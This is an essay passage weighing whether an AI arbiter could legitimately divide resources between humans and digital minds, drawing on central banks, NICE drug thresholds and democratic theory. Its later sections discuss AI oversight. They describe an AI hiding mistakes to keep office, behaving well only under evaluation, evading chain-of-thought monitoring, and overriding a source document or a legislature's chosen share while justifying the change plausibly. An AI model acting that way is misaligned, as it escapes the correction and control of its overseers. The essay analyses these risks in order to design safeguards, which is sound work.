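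Alesina and Tabellini note that Maskin and Tirole think politicians may do worse than judges when a majority wants to take what belongs to a minority. Digital minds without votes would be in the minority's position, and so would humans if digital minds outnumbered them at the polls. This is a good reason to let an independent body protect both groups, but it doesn't settle how much each should get. Maskin and Tirole also thought that judges should have less discretion than politicians, because voters can't remove a judge whose aims turn out to be wrong. A judge who enforces a minimum income written into a constitution has much less discretion than one who decides what the minimum should be.

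### Dietsch's objection

The philosopher Peter Dietsch doubts that even central banks can meet the condition about distribution. In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2020) he argues that they can't do their job without making distributive choices. A central bank that wants people to spend more might cut interest rates or buy large quantities of bonds. Buying bonds tends to raise the prices of financial assets, most of which belong to wealthier people. A different tool might raise spending as much but benefit different people, so the choice between them affects who gains, even if officials are thinking only about inflation.

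In a 2017 exchange that Tucker quotes, the economist and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers said that central banks' influence over who gets credit brings their work closer to policies that democracies normally leave to elected institutions. He thought it possible that their independence "can no longer be justified in its current form."

Defenders of Tucker's view can reply that his condition rules out big distributive choices, not every decision with distributive effects. A central bank that raises interest rates to meet its inflation target is not trying to reward savers. This reply works well for ordinary changes in interest rates, though economists disagree about how large their distributive effects are. It works less well when a bank has two ways to meet its target and knows who will gain from each.

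They can also say that the government should compensate the losers through taxes and benefits, but it might not do so. In the 2003 draft, Alesina and Tabellini found that politicians have a reason to compensate losers, because they want the losers' votes, whereas an official judged on total output will ignore them. So this reply requires politicians to pay attention to what the central bank does.

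Another option is to restrict the bank's tools. Money and Banking argues for clearer limits on large asset purchases, with the tightest limits on the tools that redistribute most. Tucker would have central banks buy as little as their goal allows, spread purchases of private assets across as many sectors as possible and choose individual assets by formula where they can. These restrictions give officials less choice over who benefits, but they might make it harder to respond to a crisis that nobody foresaw.

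Finally, one could agree with Dietsch and let central banks weigh distributive effects openly. This would make them a better precedent for an AI that chooses shares, but Tucker's defence of their independence would no longer apply. The restrictions seem the most promising reply for anyone who wants to keep that defence. They reduce the problem without removing it, since people who apply a goal nearly always have some choice about how to do it.

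### NICE and the price of a year of life

Drug appraisal in England shows how a political value and expert judgement can be combined. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the National Health Service should pay for. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in worse health counts for less.

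A hypothetical drug costs £13,000 more than the current treatment. Patients live for four years with either treatment, but the drug raises their quality of life from 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect health. The gain is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 QALYs, so the drug costs an extra £13,000 ÷ 0.4 = £32,500 per QALY gained.

Until 2026 NICE normally wanted a new medicine to cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and this drug would have been too expensive. On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000, as NICE (2025) reported. The drug now falls inside the range, although its evidence and patients are the same. NICE doesn't automatically approve everything inside the range, because its committees also consider other evidence.

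The government had agreed to the increase in a trade deal with the United States. In return, Britain received a 0% tariff on pharmaceuticals, according to Pulse's *UK-US price deal sees increase to NICE threshold on new medicines*. The health secretary had no legal power at that point to impose the new range on NICE, as a minister acknowledged in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs*, so the government changed the regulations. The new regulations came into force on 24 March 2026, and NICE began using the higher range in April.

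Ministers may now direct NICE on the threshold, in its standard appraisals of medicines and other technologies and in its programme for very rare diseases, but they may not use this power to change its other methods. NICE no longer has to consult the public on changes that follow from a direction, though it may still ask how best to carry them out. The government defended this arrangement in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) by calling the threshold "a matter of public policy", since it affects how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. This is close to Tucker's line, because politicians decide what an extra year of healthy life is worth to the health service and experts decide whether a drug provides it at that price.

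Of the 203 respondents to the government's consultation, 76% opposed ending NICE's duty to consult, and many warned of political interference. According to the UK Parliament's page on the *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, one parliamentary committee found the government's explanation inadequate, and another thought the government had made "unusual or unexpected use" of its powers. Motions against the regulations lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Elected politicians chose the number, as Tucker would want, but they agreed it with a foreign government before consulting anyone at home, whereas he would want a wide public debate first.

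The threshold is also clearly a choice about how to divide resources. In *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision*, the health economist Rhiannon Tudor Edwards (2026) argues that paying more for new drugs will leave less for existing services and for preventing illness. She cites research from York University suggesting that £3 billion spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, around three times as many as treatment would. On those figures, £13,000 spent on treatment in general would produce roughly 0.9 QALYs, more than twice what the invented drug offers. The people who gain from the new range are easier to identify than the patients who will miss out on something else, whom nobody can name. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year, and a trade body for drug companies estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall (2026)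 reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*.

Ministers who set the threshold still do not control every value judgement. If NICE scored the improvement in quality of life slightly lower, so that the drug gained 0.35 QALYs instead of 0.4, the cost would be about £37,100 per QALY and the drug would be too expensive again. NICE bases its scores on surveys that ask members of the public to judge how bad different states of health are. It also accepts higher prices for treatments for some severe conditions. Both methods affect which patients get help, and ministers cannot use their new power to change them. They could, though, change the separate threshold for very rare diseases, which is up to ten times the standard one.

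### What this leaves for an AI arbiter

On this view, an AI may apply shares that others have set. Suppose a legislature decides that digital minds should have 30% of a country's computing power and that every human should have a guaranteed minimum of energy. The AI could measure how much each group received, rule that a company had withheld computing time from a particular digital mind, and order the company to make up the difference. It could also predict shortages and publish the likely effects of changing the digital minds' share to 25% or 35%, but the legislature would have to choose the share.

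The NICE example suggests that a legislature should be careful about which numbers it leaves to the AI. Suppose it told the AI to divide energy so that humans and digital minds had equal welfare per head. The AI would still have to decide how much welfare each being gets from a unit of energy and whether two identical copies count as one head or two, and its answers would determine the shares. Under Tucker's fourth condition, the legislature would have to settle those questions too, or avoid them by setting the shares directly.

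An AI that followed such instructions perfectly could still enforce an unjust division. If only humans could vote, they might give digital minds almost nothing, and an AI with no power to change the figure would have to carry out that decision. This view does not allow the AI to correct the legislature in such cases. The closest alternative would be a constitutional minimum for each group, which the AI could enforce against the legislature but could not set itself.

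Circumstances might also change in ways the legislature had not foreseen. Tucker thinks that when an independent body reaches the limits of its powers in an emergency, elected politicians should decide whether to extend them. An AI arbiter would likewise have to send the question back to the legislature and wait, even if it could work out a new division in seconds. The legislature could decide in advance what happens during the delay, for example that the old shares stay in force until it votes on new ones.

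## The view that unelected bodies lack authority even when they decide well

Tucker's limits rest on the assumption that independent bodies have a right to decide as long as they keep to their proper tasks. Some democratic theorists deny that deciding well gives anyone that right. If they are correct, central banks and constitutional courts need another justification, and until they have one they are a poor precedent for AI.

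### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but denies that those people should therefore rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what is best for a patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

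Estlund thinks expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority, because people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. Even if the pope knew God's will, a state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. An objection counts only if it comes from what Estlund calls a qualified point of view, and he disqualifies, for example, the belief that one race has a right to rule others. But a qualified view can be mistaken and still defeat a claim to rule. So even if Adelstein's morally reflective AI were the best philosopher that ever existed, its wisdom alone would not oblige people with reasonable doubts to obey it.

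In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund used the same argument against giving economists extra votes. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right.

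Estlund agrees with Caplan that numbers aren't enough. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a coin toss would be as good as an election, since everyone would have the same zero chance of changing the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convict he privately thinks is innocent, because a proper trial has some tendency to reach the truth. If juries gave verdicts at random, the jailer would have much less reason to respect them. Similarly, Estlund thinks people must usually pay a tax set by a working democracy even if the tax is unjust. He wants the most reliable procedure that is acceptable to all qualified views, even if a more reliable one exists.

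Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, doesn't require people's actual consent for authority, since most of them never gave any. He suggests that an arrangement can have authority if it would be wrong to refuse consent to it. An AI arbiter might meet that condition, but only if its reliability were apparent to every qualified point of view, including those of people who disagree about what a fair division is.

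*Authority and Expertise* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on acceptability. It argues that experts can have authority because they make up for other people's unreliability, but only if much the same unreliability doesn't undermine the policy of obeying them. People who are bad at judging fair shares may be equally bad at judging which AI is fair.

None of this shows that the Federal Reserve lacks authority, because its officials can say that Congress gave them the job and don't have to claim that their knowledge entitles them to it. Supporters of an AI arbiter could say the same if a legislature appointed it, but they would then have to show that a legislature may hand over this kind of decision.

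### Settling disagreements about rights by vote

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that legislatures should usually keep the final say on rights. He opposes "strong" judicial review, in which a court can refuse to apply a law that it thinks violates rights. Under Britain's weaker form, judges can declare a law incompatible with human rights, but the law stays in force unless the government and Parliament change it.

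Waldron makes his argument for a society that meets four conditions:

1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for the legislature.
2. Its courts also work reasonably well and are independent of politics.
3. Most people and most officials care about individual and minority rights.
4. They disagree, substantially and in good faith, about what those rights require.

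His examples of such disagreements include abortion, hate speech and the legitimacy of redistribution. Suppose a citizen loses on one of these issues and asks why a few hundred legislators should decide it, and why by majority vote. The answer is that she had the same say as everyone else in choosing them, and that majority voting gives each opinion as much weight as possible while weighting all opinions equally. Judges have no comparable answer because they represent nobody, yet they also settle their disagreements by counting votes, as in the 5–4 ruling on Lisa Cook.

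Better results might excuse this inequality, but Waldron doubts that courts produce them. American courts struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. In the 1960s, Britain's Parliament held debates that he considers serious and responsible before liberalising the law on abortion and homosexuality and abolishing the death penalty for murder. These examples count against assuming that courts get better results, though they don't show that legislatures generally do.

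Waldron also rejects two arguments that supporters of an AI arbiter might borrow. The first compares limits on a majority to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Waldron thinks this comparison works when people are guarding against temptation, but not when they have honestly changed their minds about what is right. The second is that a majority shouldn't judge its own case. He replies that somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it will be ruling on whether their own view is acceptable.

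In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Ronald Dworkin defended courts by arguing that majority voting has no authority over people whom the majority treats with contempt. If terrorists vote on whether to kill a hostage, giving the hostage a vote doesn't make the result legitimate. So when a court correctly strikes down a law that denies some citizens equal status, Dworkin thinks the country becomes more democratic. Waldron answers that citizens need to take each other's rights seriously, but can't all be expected to judge those rights correctly, since no society would pass that test.

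John Hart Ely gave courts a narrower job in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He wanted judges to act like referees, who step in when one side is gaining an unfair advantage but don't choose the winner. Judges should act when those in power block the normal routes to political change, or when prejudice keeps a minority from finding allies. This is probably the most secure defence, because Waldron himself finds it plausible for minorities in that position. But it gives much less support to courts that decide how to divide resources than to courts that repair the political process.

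Fallon (2008) argues in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* that failing to protect a right and protecting it too much are different errors. If the first is usually worse, a second check can be useful even when judges are no wiser than legislators. Suppose that of 100 proposals that violate rights, a legislature would pass 20, and a court would miss one in five of those. Only four would survive, though the court would also strike down some harmless laws by mistake. This argument suits a prisoner's claim against the state better than the division of a fixed supply of energy. Neither error would be safe there, because protecting the digital minds' share too much could leave humans with too little.

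### Power that people cannot check

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Cristina Lafont objects to institutions that require "blind deference", where citizens must obey decisions they have no control over. Everyone relies on others for facts, and *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) distinguishes this informational deference from political deference. For example, an engineer's estimate of how much electricity a data centre needs doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

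She worries about rule by experts because a policy also has to be justified to the people who must comply with it. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains her argument that experts who bypass public debate fail to provide this justification and end up out of step with the public. She is more favourable to courts, because a citizen who challenges a law can make everyone else discuss whether it respects that citizen's rights.

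No country comes close to Lafont's ideal, in which all citizens can endorse the laws they live under, and most voters couldn't describe most of the laws their representatives pass. A more realistic requirement would be that people can get reasons for a decision and have some way of changing it. Blinder's tax authority might meet it.

Philip Pettit is concerned instead with freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that someone with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. An AI arbiter that gave everyone a generous share would leave them unfree in the same sense if nobody could challenge its rulings or remove it.

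Yet Pettit doesn't want elected politicians to decide everything, because a majority can also hold unchecked power. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, therefore argues that democracy needs both elections and ways to contest decisions, such as an opposition or an independent judiciary. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, defines democracy by its goal of empowering ordinary people and rejects the common view that it consists only of competitive elections.

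In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit defends taking some decisions away from politicians, because electoral interests can distort even well-meaning politicians' judgement. A summary from IEET, an institute for technology ethics, lists his examples as electoral districts, the money supply, criminal sentencing and economic statistics. Electoral districts are the clearest case, since a governing party could draw them to stay in power. His view could therefore permit an AI with some public authority, provided that the people under it had an effective way to contest what it did.

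Defenders of independent bodies often add, as Blinder did, that a legislature hasn't surrendered a power it can take back. *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris 2025) describes a system built on this idea. If Australia's treasurer and central bank can't agree on monetary policy, the government can impose its own, but it must accept responsibility and put both sides' explanations before Parliament. No government has used this override, though former prime minister Paul Keating says that threatening to use it worked. A recent attempt to abolish it failed, and Morris thinks Australia should keep it because setting interest rates involves large distributive choices.

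An unused override can also be a weak safeguard. Canadian legislatures may pass certain laws "notwithstanding" the rights in the Charter, but they rarely do. Waldron thinks the procedure misrepresents legislatures by making them appear to reject a right when they only disagree with judges about what it means. Overruling an AI arbiter on what digital minds are owed could carry the same stigma. An override also protects only those who can influence the legislature, so it would be little help to digital minds without a vote.

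### When the electorate is in dispute

A human citizen who loses a vote can at least be told that she had an equal say, which would be untrue of a digital mind that has interests but no vote. If humans alone voted on how to divide energy, the vote would treat only humans as equals. Waldron's condition about democratic institutions would not be met if digital minds had a claim to vote, and his condition about respect for minority rights might not be met either.

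Waldron distinguishes the majority that wins a vote from the majority whose rights or interests are at stake. On abortion these are usually different groups, since many men and women vote on each side. He thinks the danger of tyranny is greatest when the two groups are the same, as when white legislators vote for white privilege. A vote by humans on their own share of resources would come close to this, although some humans would side with the digital minds.

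*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* holds that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small percentage of those it governs. It warns that a state could soon become illegitimate in this way if it let a developer mass-produce digital minds. That would be true only if the digital minds had such rights, and people would disagree about whether they do.

A vote can't easily settle who should be able to vote, a difficulty that political theorists call the boundary problem. Suppose a community has 100 humans, of whom 40 want to give the vote to 50 digital minds. The proposal loses by 60 to 40 if only humans vote, but wins by 90 to 60 if the digital minds also vote and all support it. The result therefore depends on who can vote, which is what the vote was meant to decide. Waldron says that women excluded from a decision about the democratic process could still object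 on grounds of equality. Digital minds with a claim to membership could make the same objection.

If every digital mind had a vote, a side losing 26 million to 24 million among humans could win by making just over two million copies of a reliable supporter. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds to support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the one-person, one-vote rule. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them.

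Copying also undermines a different argument for majority rule, which rests on the quality of its decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if the voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time. Three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority about 65% of the time. Three copies that always agree will be right only 60% of the time. (A court of nine identical AI judges would have the same weakness.)

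A society could instead give each original mind one vote to share among all its copies. That would remove most of the advantage of copying, but a thousand copies might lead separate lives and want different things. Each would still have only a thousandth of a vote, however much a decision affected it.

These problems weaken the case for plain majority rule, but they don't establish that experts or an AI should decide instead. Waldron makes a similar point about courts. His argument against judicial review doesn't hold when his conditions fail, but people who want judges to decide must still show that judges would do better. Judges can help an excluded minority only if they care more about its rights than voters do, and they may share the voters' prejudices. Supporters of an AI arbiter would likewise have to show that it would do better than majority rule.

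Estlund's objection would also be harder to meet in a society of humans and digital minds. Digital minds could have their own reasonable doubts about an arbiter, so it would have to be acceptable from more points of view. Having a legislature appoint the arbiter wouldn't remove those doubts, since either group might reject the electorate that chose the legislature.

Ely's argument suggests a smaller job for an independent body, which might be partly or wholly an AI. It could investigate whether someone had copied digital minds to swing an election, or stop a majority from taking the vote away from its opponents. This would resemble the work of the commissions that draw electoral districts. But those commissions don't decide who belongs to the electorate, so they offer no precedent for letting an AI decide which digital minds may vote.

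## The view that an AI is not the same kind of delegate

Estlund's and Waldron's objections apply to human experts as much as to machines. Someone who rejects those objections and is content with central banks and constitutional courts could still refuse to give an AI similar authority. Rost offers one reason, arguing that people can control expert bodies only because the experts think in roughly the same way as everyone else. He calls this condition cognitive comparability. A legislator may know less than a central banker, but she can follow the banker's explanation and may notice when it is bad. Rost thinks political theorists have rarely examined this condition because every government so far has met it.

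### Rost's six tests

Rost applies six tests to existing institutions and then to an imagined superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution across most of the work of government. In his scenario, the constitution confines the AI to one field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep every other power, can suspend or replace the AI, and must renew its authority at regular intervals. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so his objections don't depend on it having bad aims.

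| Test | What it asks | Human example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Judges who consult a secret risk score when sentencing | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Dictators in ancient Rome | Depends on technical progress |
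| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Fails, though better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, though better design might help |

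Rost calls four of the failures structural, meaning they would affect any version of this arrangement and get worse as the capability gap widens. Better institutions might repair two of them. An independent reviewer could police the limits of the AI's remit, and several AI systems could check one another so that government didn't depend on one. He knows of no similar repair for legitimacy or non-domination. Nobody has worked out how to justify a decision to people who can't understand the justification, or what it would mean to contest a power, as Pettit requires, when it outperforms everyone who might contest it.

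### Three checks that fail together

Rost divides accountability into transparency, a duty to answer questions, and exposure to sanctions. A central bank can be weak on one and strong on the others. If it kept its minutes secret, legislators could still ask the governor why inflation was 6% when the target was 2%, and politicians could replace her when her term ended.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of these checks misses one bad decision in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same bad decision only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But if all three depend on the overseers' ability to judge the work, and the overseers can't judge one bad decision in five, 20% of bad decisions will get through. A fourth check that relied on the same ability wouldn't help.

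Rost expects a superintelligence to have this effect on oversight. Readers might not be able to follow its published reasoning, and committee members who questioned it couldn't tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one. They might still be able to dismiss the AI, but they wouldn't know whether it deserved dismissal. They couldn't simply judge it by its results either, because an AI that understood the measures of success better than they did could influence those measures. It might also be the only one able to tell whether the measures still captured what people cared about.

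Sanctions probably preserve more of an arbiter's independence than this suggests. A legislature could refuse to renew an AI's authority just because too many people distrusted it. That would protect people from some bad arbiters but also remove some good ones, and the threat of non-renewal would give an arbiter more reason to be popular than to be right.

### Hidden reasoning and reasoning that nobody could follow

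Rost calls it opacity when people cannot see an AI's reasons, either because a company keeps them secret or because researchers lack the tools to read them. His example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer treated the method as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court still let judges consult the program, but it required warnings about the program's limits and did not let the score determine a sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Its calculations were simple enough that people could have understood them if the developer had disclosed them.

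Incomprehensibility is a deeper problem, because people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. A diligent reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion, but a superintelligence might rely on steps that no human could follow. Rost thinks only incomprehensibility makes the failure of legitimacy structural. He accepts that better engineering might solve the problem if the reasoning turned out to be merely opaque.

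A decade earlier, Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* raised a similar worry about much simpler systems. By algocracy he means government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kitchen appliances. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the computer. Danaher argues that people must be able to take part in and understand public decisions for those decisions to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on such systems makes both harder.

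Danaher doubts that human review would solve this. If the reviewers can't understand the system, their review is of little use. If only specialists can understand it, everyone else has to trust the specialists, which brings back rule by experts. He also sees two problems with giving each citizen a personal AI adviser. Somebody else would have to build the adviser, and evidence from teams of humans and chess computers suggests that people may do best by deferring to the machine. He still doesn't want to abolish these systems, since they can catch tax evaders and might be less biased than officials.

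*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights. On that view, an opaque arbiter that violated nobody's rights could be legitimate. People would still need a way to find out whether it had violated anyone's rights.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, proposes a standard that today's systems could meet more easily. He argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether the people using power have a right to it and are following proper procedures. Citizens need to know which rules the model applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a trivial change would have reversed the result, and which humans were responsible. They don't need a technical account of the model. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal,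 an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. The fault was a rule for averaging income that the government had no right to apply, and people could see this without understanding advanced computing.

Lazar considers the objection that most people would choose a medicine that works over one that doctors can explain. He replies that trials can measure whether a medicine works, that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctor and patient want the same outcome. An AI that divided resources would lack at least two of these advantages, because no trial can establish what a fair share is, and humans and digital minds may want different divisions.

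An AI could meet much of Lazar's standard if it applied a 30% share that a legislature had chosen, even if nobody understood its inner workings. The standard would be harder to meet for an AI that chose the share itself, because Lazar also wants citizens to see the value judgements behind a decision so they can object to them. He compares a community that can't do this to a person who follows a horoscope and happens to prosper. The person has done well but is less self-governing than someone who made the same choices and understood why.

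### Does the framework guarantee its own result?

Rost takes his tests largely from theories that require governments to explain themselves to the people they govern, then applies those tests to something he has defined as far beyond those people. He anticipates the complaint that this is circular and gives two replies.

He points out that the tests give mixed results for human institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, while the secret risk score partly fails the legitimacy test. This shows that the tests aren't biased against every institution, but they might still be biased against a superintelligence. His conclusion that the usual checks fail also depends heavily on his definition of a "radical" gap, which is one where overseers can no longer judge the delegate well enough to keep those checks going. The definition leaves open whether any real AI will reach that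 point.

His other reply is more persuasive. He admits that the tests contain democratic commitments and says that the failures reveal the unstated assumptions behind those commitments. Someone who cares only about results might reject the commitments altogether, as Adelstein nearly does. But judging an arbiter by its results requires a way to recognise bad results without relying on the arbiter, so that person has to answer Rost's argument too.

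The argument therefore applies only to a radical capability gap. Rost thinks his questions are useful for existing systems, but his four structural failures belong to the extreme case. An AI that reads electricity meters and applies a published formula may be no harder to oversee than a central bank. The size of the gap also depends on who the overseer is. Digital minds that think much faster than people might follow an arbiter's reasoning when humans can't. In a dispute between the two, the digital minds could then hold the arbiter to account, while the humans would have to trust their rivals' word that it was acting properly.

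### How administrative law oversees experts

When the gap is smaller, governments already have ways to control delegates who know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo draws lessons from administrative law, which governs bodies such as environmental and transport regulators. An agency usually knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the judges who review it, and it may drift from its original purpose.

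In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit if it wants the agency to decide a major question. Before making a rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. A court can then check whether the agency considered the whole record of evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones it thought of later.

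Judges can do this without being experts. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had argued that the seat belts might not do much good, but it had not explained why it didn't just require airbags, and the judges could notice that omission without knowing how to design a car.

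Caputo also discusses computing power, which AI companies already ration among their users. He suggests that if access becomes essential to modern life, users may need enforceable rights to it and fair procedures like those for important public benefits. An AI that allocated computing power between humans and digital minds could publish a draft, answer objections from both groups and keep a record for a court to review. Any large change could require a human's approval.

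These procedures only partly answer Rost's argument. The judges could see the gap in the agency's explanation partly because the agency's opponents, who had their own experts, pointed it out. If no opponent could understand an AI well enough to find a flaw, the court would have a complete record but would not know what was wrong with it. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits some AI problems badly. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) observe that legal standards for delegation, giving reasons and judicial review are still tied to human officials.

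### Dismissal, reputation and professional standing

Human officials can be dismissed for behaving badly and, as in Alesina and Tabellini's model, they care what their peers and future employers think of them. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once, although he could have served for six months. Rost thinks the office worked because Romans expected dictators to step down and could make life difficult for those who didn't.

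None of this would necessarily restrain an AI. A legislature could replace one AI model with another, which would remove a bad decision-maker much as a dismissal does, so Rost goes a little too far in saying that replacing personnel has no analogue when the delegate isn't a person. But the threat of replacement might not deter bad decisions, because the AI may not care whether it keeps the job. Developers could try to make it care, but an AI that wanted to stay in office would have a reason to hide its mistakes. Retraining could change how it behaves, though that is more like repairing a machine than punishing an official.

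The people behind the AI can still be punished. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat the companies and public bodies that build or use decision-making systems as agents of the public. They argue that these agents may claim trade secrecy to hide self-serving choices. Under their proposal, a suspicious pattern of errors would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the agents could try to rebut. If an AI arbiter underpaid digital minds in 8% of their wage claims and humans in 2% of theirs, its developer might have to explain the difference or reveal more about how the arbiter worked.

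That would work for wages, because a contract sets the right payment, but not for the overall division, where people disagree about what counts as an error. Fines and lost contracts could also give a developer the wrong incentives. If only humans could sue it or cancel its contract, it would have more reason to avoid mistakes that hurt humans than mistakes that hurt digital minds.

### Ways an AI might be easier to check

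In some respects an AI should be easier to examine than a human judge. Auditors can have it decide the same case thousands of times, changing one fact each time, with no memory of its earlier decisions. Suppose they write 1,000 claims about withheld computing time and submit each one twice, naming a human as the claimant in one version and a digital mind in the other. If the AI awards full compensation to 900 of the humans and only 700 of the digital minds, the auditors have found a difference that might take decades to detect in a human court.

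Auditors would still have to interpret the test results. Lazar warns that testers often can't change someone's race in a hypothetical case while holding everything else constant, because race is connected to so much else in a person's life. Replacing a human with a digital mind raises the same problem, since an hour of computing time may be a convenience to the human but an hour of life to the digital mind. Rost also notes the danger that an AI will behave well during an evaluation and pursue different aims in real use. Auditors could reduce this risk by hiding test cases among real ones, if they could make the two indistinguishable.

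Developers can also keep much fuller records of an AI's decisions than exist for judges, who deliberate in private. A log can store every instruction, piece of evidence and draft the AI used, along with the version of the model. This would give Lazar the trail he wants from each decision back to the people who authorised it. But even a complete log of the model's internal calculations wouldn't fully explain a decision. According to Rost, current methods can identify individual features inside a large model but can't yet explain its decisions.

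Finally, several AI systems could decide the same case. Even if humans didn't understand any of the systems, they could see when the systems disagreed and pause the decision until someone had investigated. Rost suggests using systems with different objectives. This matters because systems with similar training may make the same mistake, and their agreement would be no more reassuring than agreement among copies of one system.

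### How far people can trust an AI's stated reasons

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Caputo hopes that monitoring this reasoning, together with tools for looking inside the model, could give people a better guarantee than they get from human agencies. This requires the written reasoning to be faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer.

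A model's written reasoning often isn't faithful to how it reached its answer. Some experiments test this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint discloses it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason disclosed such hints less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also reports that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. So a long calculation of energy use may be more trustworthy than a paragraph about why a division is fair, since the model might have produced the same division without the paragraph.

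*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that some models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source document followed their own judgement instead. In 65% of the cases examined, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tended to depart from the source without saying so, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful about 81% of the time. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction would not have known that anything was wrong. An AI arbiter could likewise replace the share that a legislature had chosen with one it thought fairer, and defend the change well. Publishing the arbiter's instructions beside its reasons would make this easier to catch.

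A good record doesn't show that the reasons an AI gives are genuine, either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. An AI arbiter could therefore be right in every case people could check while giving false accounts of how it decided. Those accounts would be of little help in judging cases people couldn't check.

More capable models won't necessarily be easier to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI says that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning under adversarial conditions, though mostly in tests that instructed it to try. It also says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor,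 GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. A model can thus behave better while its behaviour becomes harder to verify. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy Astra's design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

Defenders of AI could reply that humans also invent reasons after the fact. Lazar answers that institutions don't have to rely on an official's account of her own mind, because others can check her procedure and her evidence. People can check an AI in the same way, perhaps more thoroughly. *Position* (2026) describes a way to test an AI's stated reasons. If an AI arbiter's stated reason for refusing a claim is that the digital mind had already received 500 hours of computing time, auditors can change the figure to 50 and run the case again. If the arbiter still refuses, and gives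 no other reason that would explain the refusal, the 500 hours were probably not the real reason.

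## Can a mandate settle who gets what? Central banks

An AI arbiter that gave honest reasons for every ruling would still need a goal. Central banks have some of the clearest goals of any body insulated from politics, and they have pursued them for decades. If a mandate can stop unelected officials from deciding who gets what, it is most likely to do so at central banks.

### From a legal goal to a bond purchase

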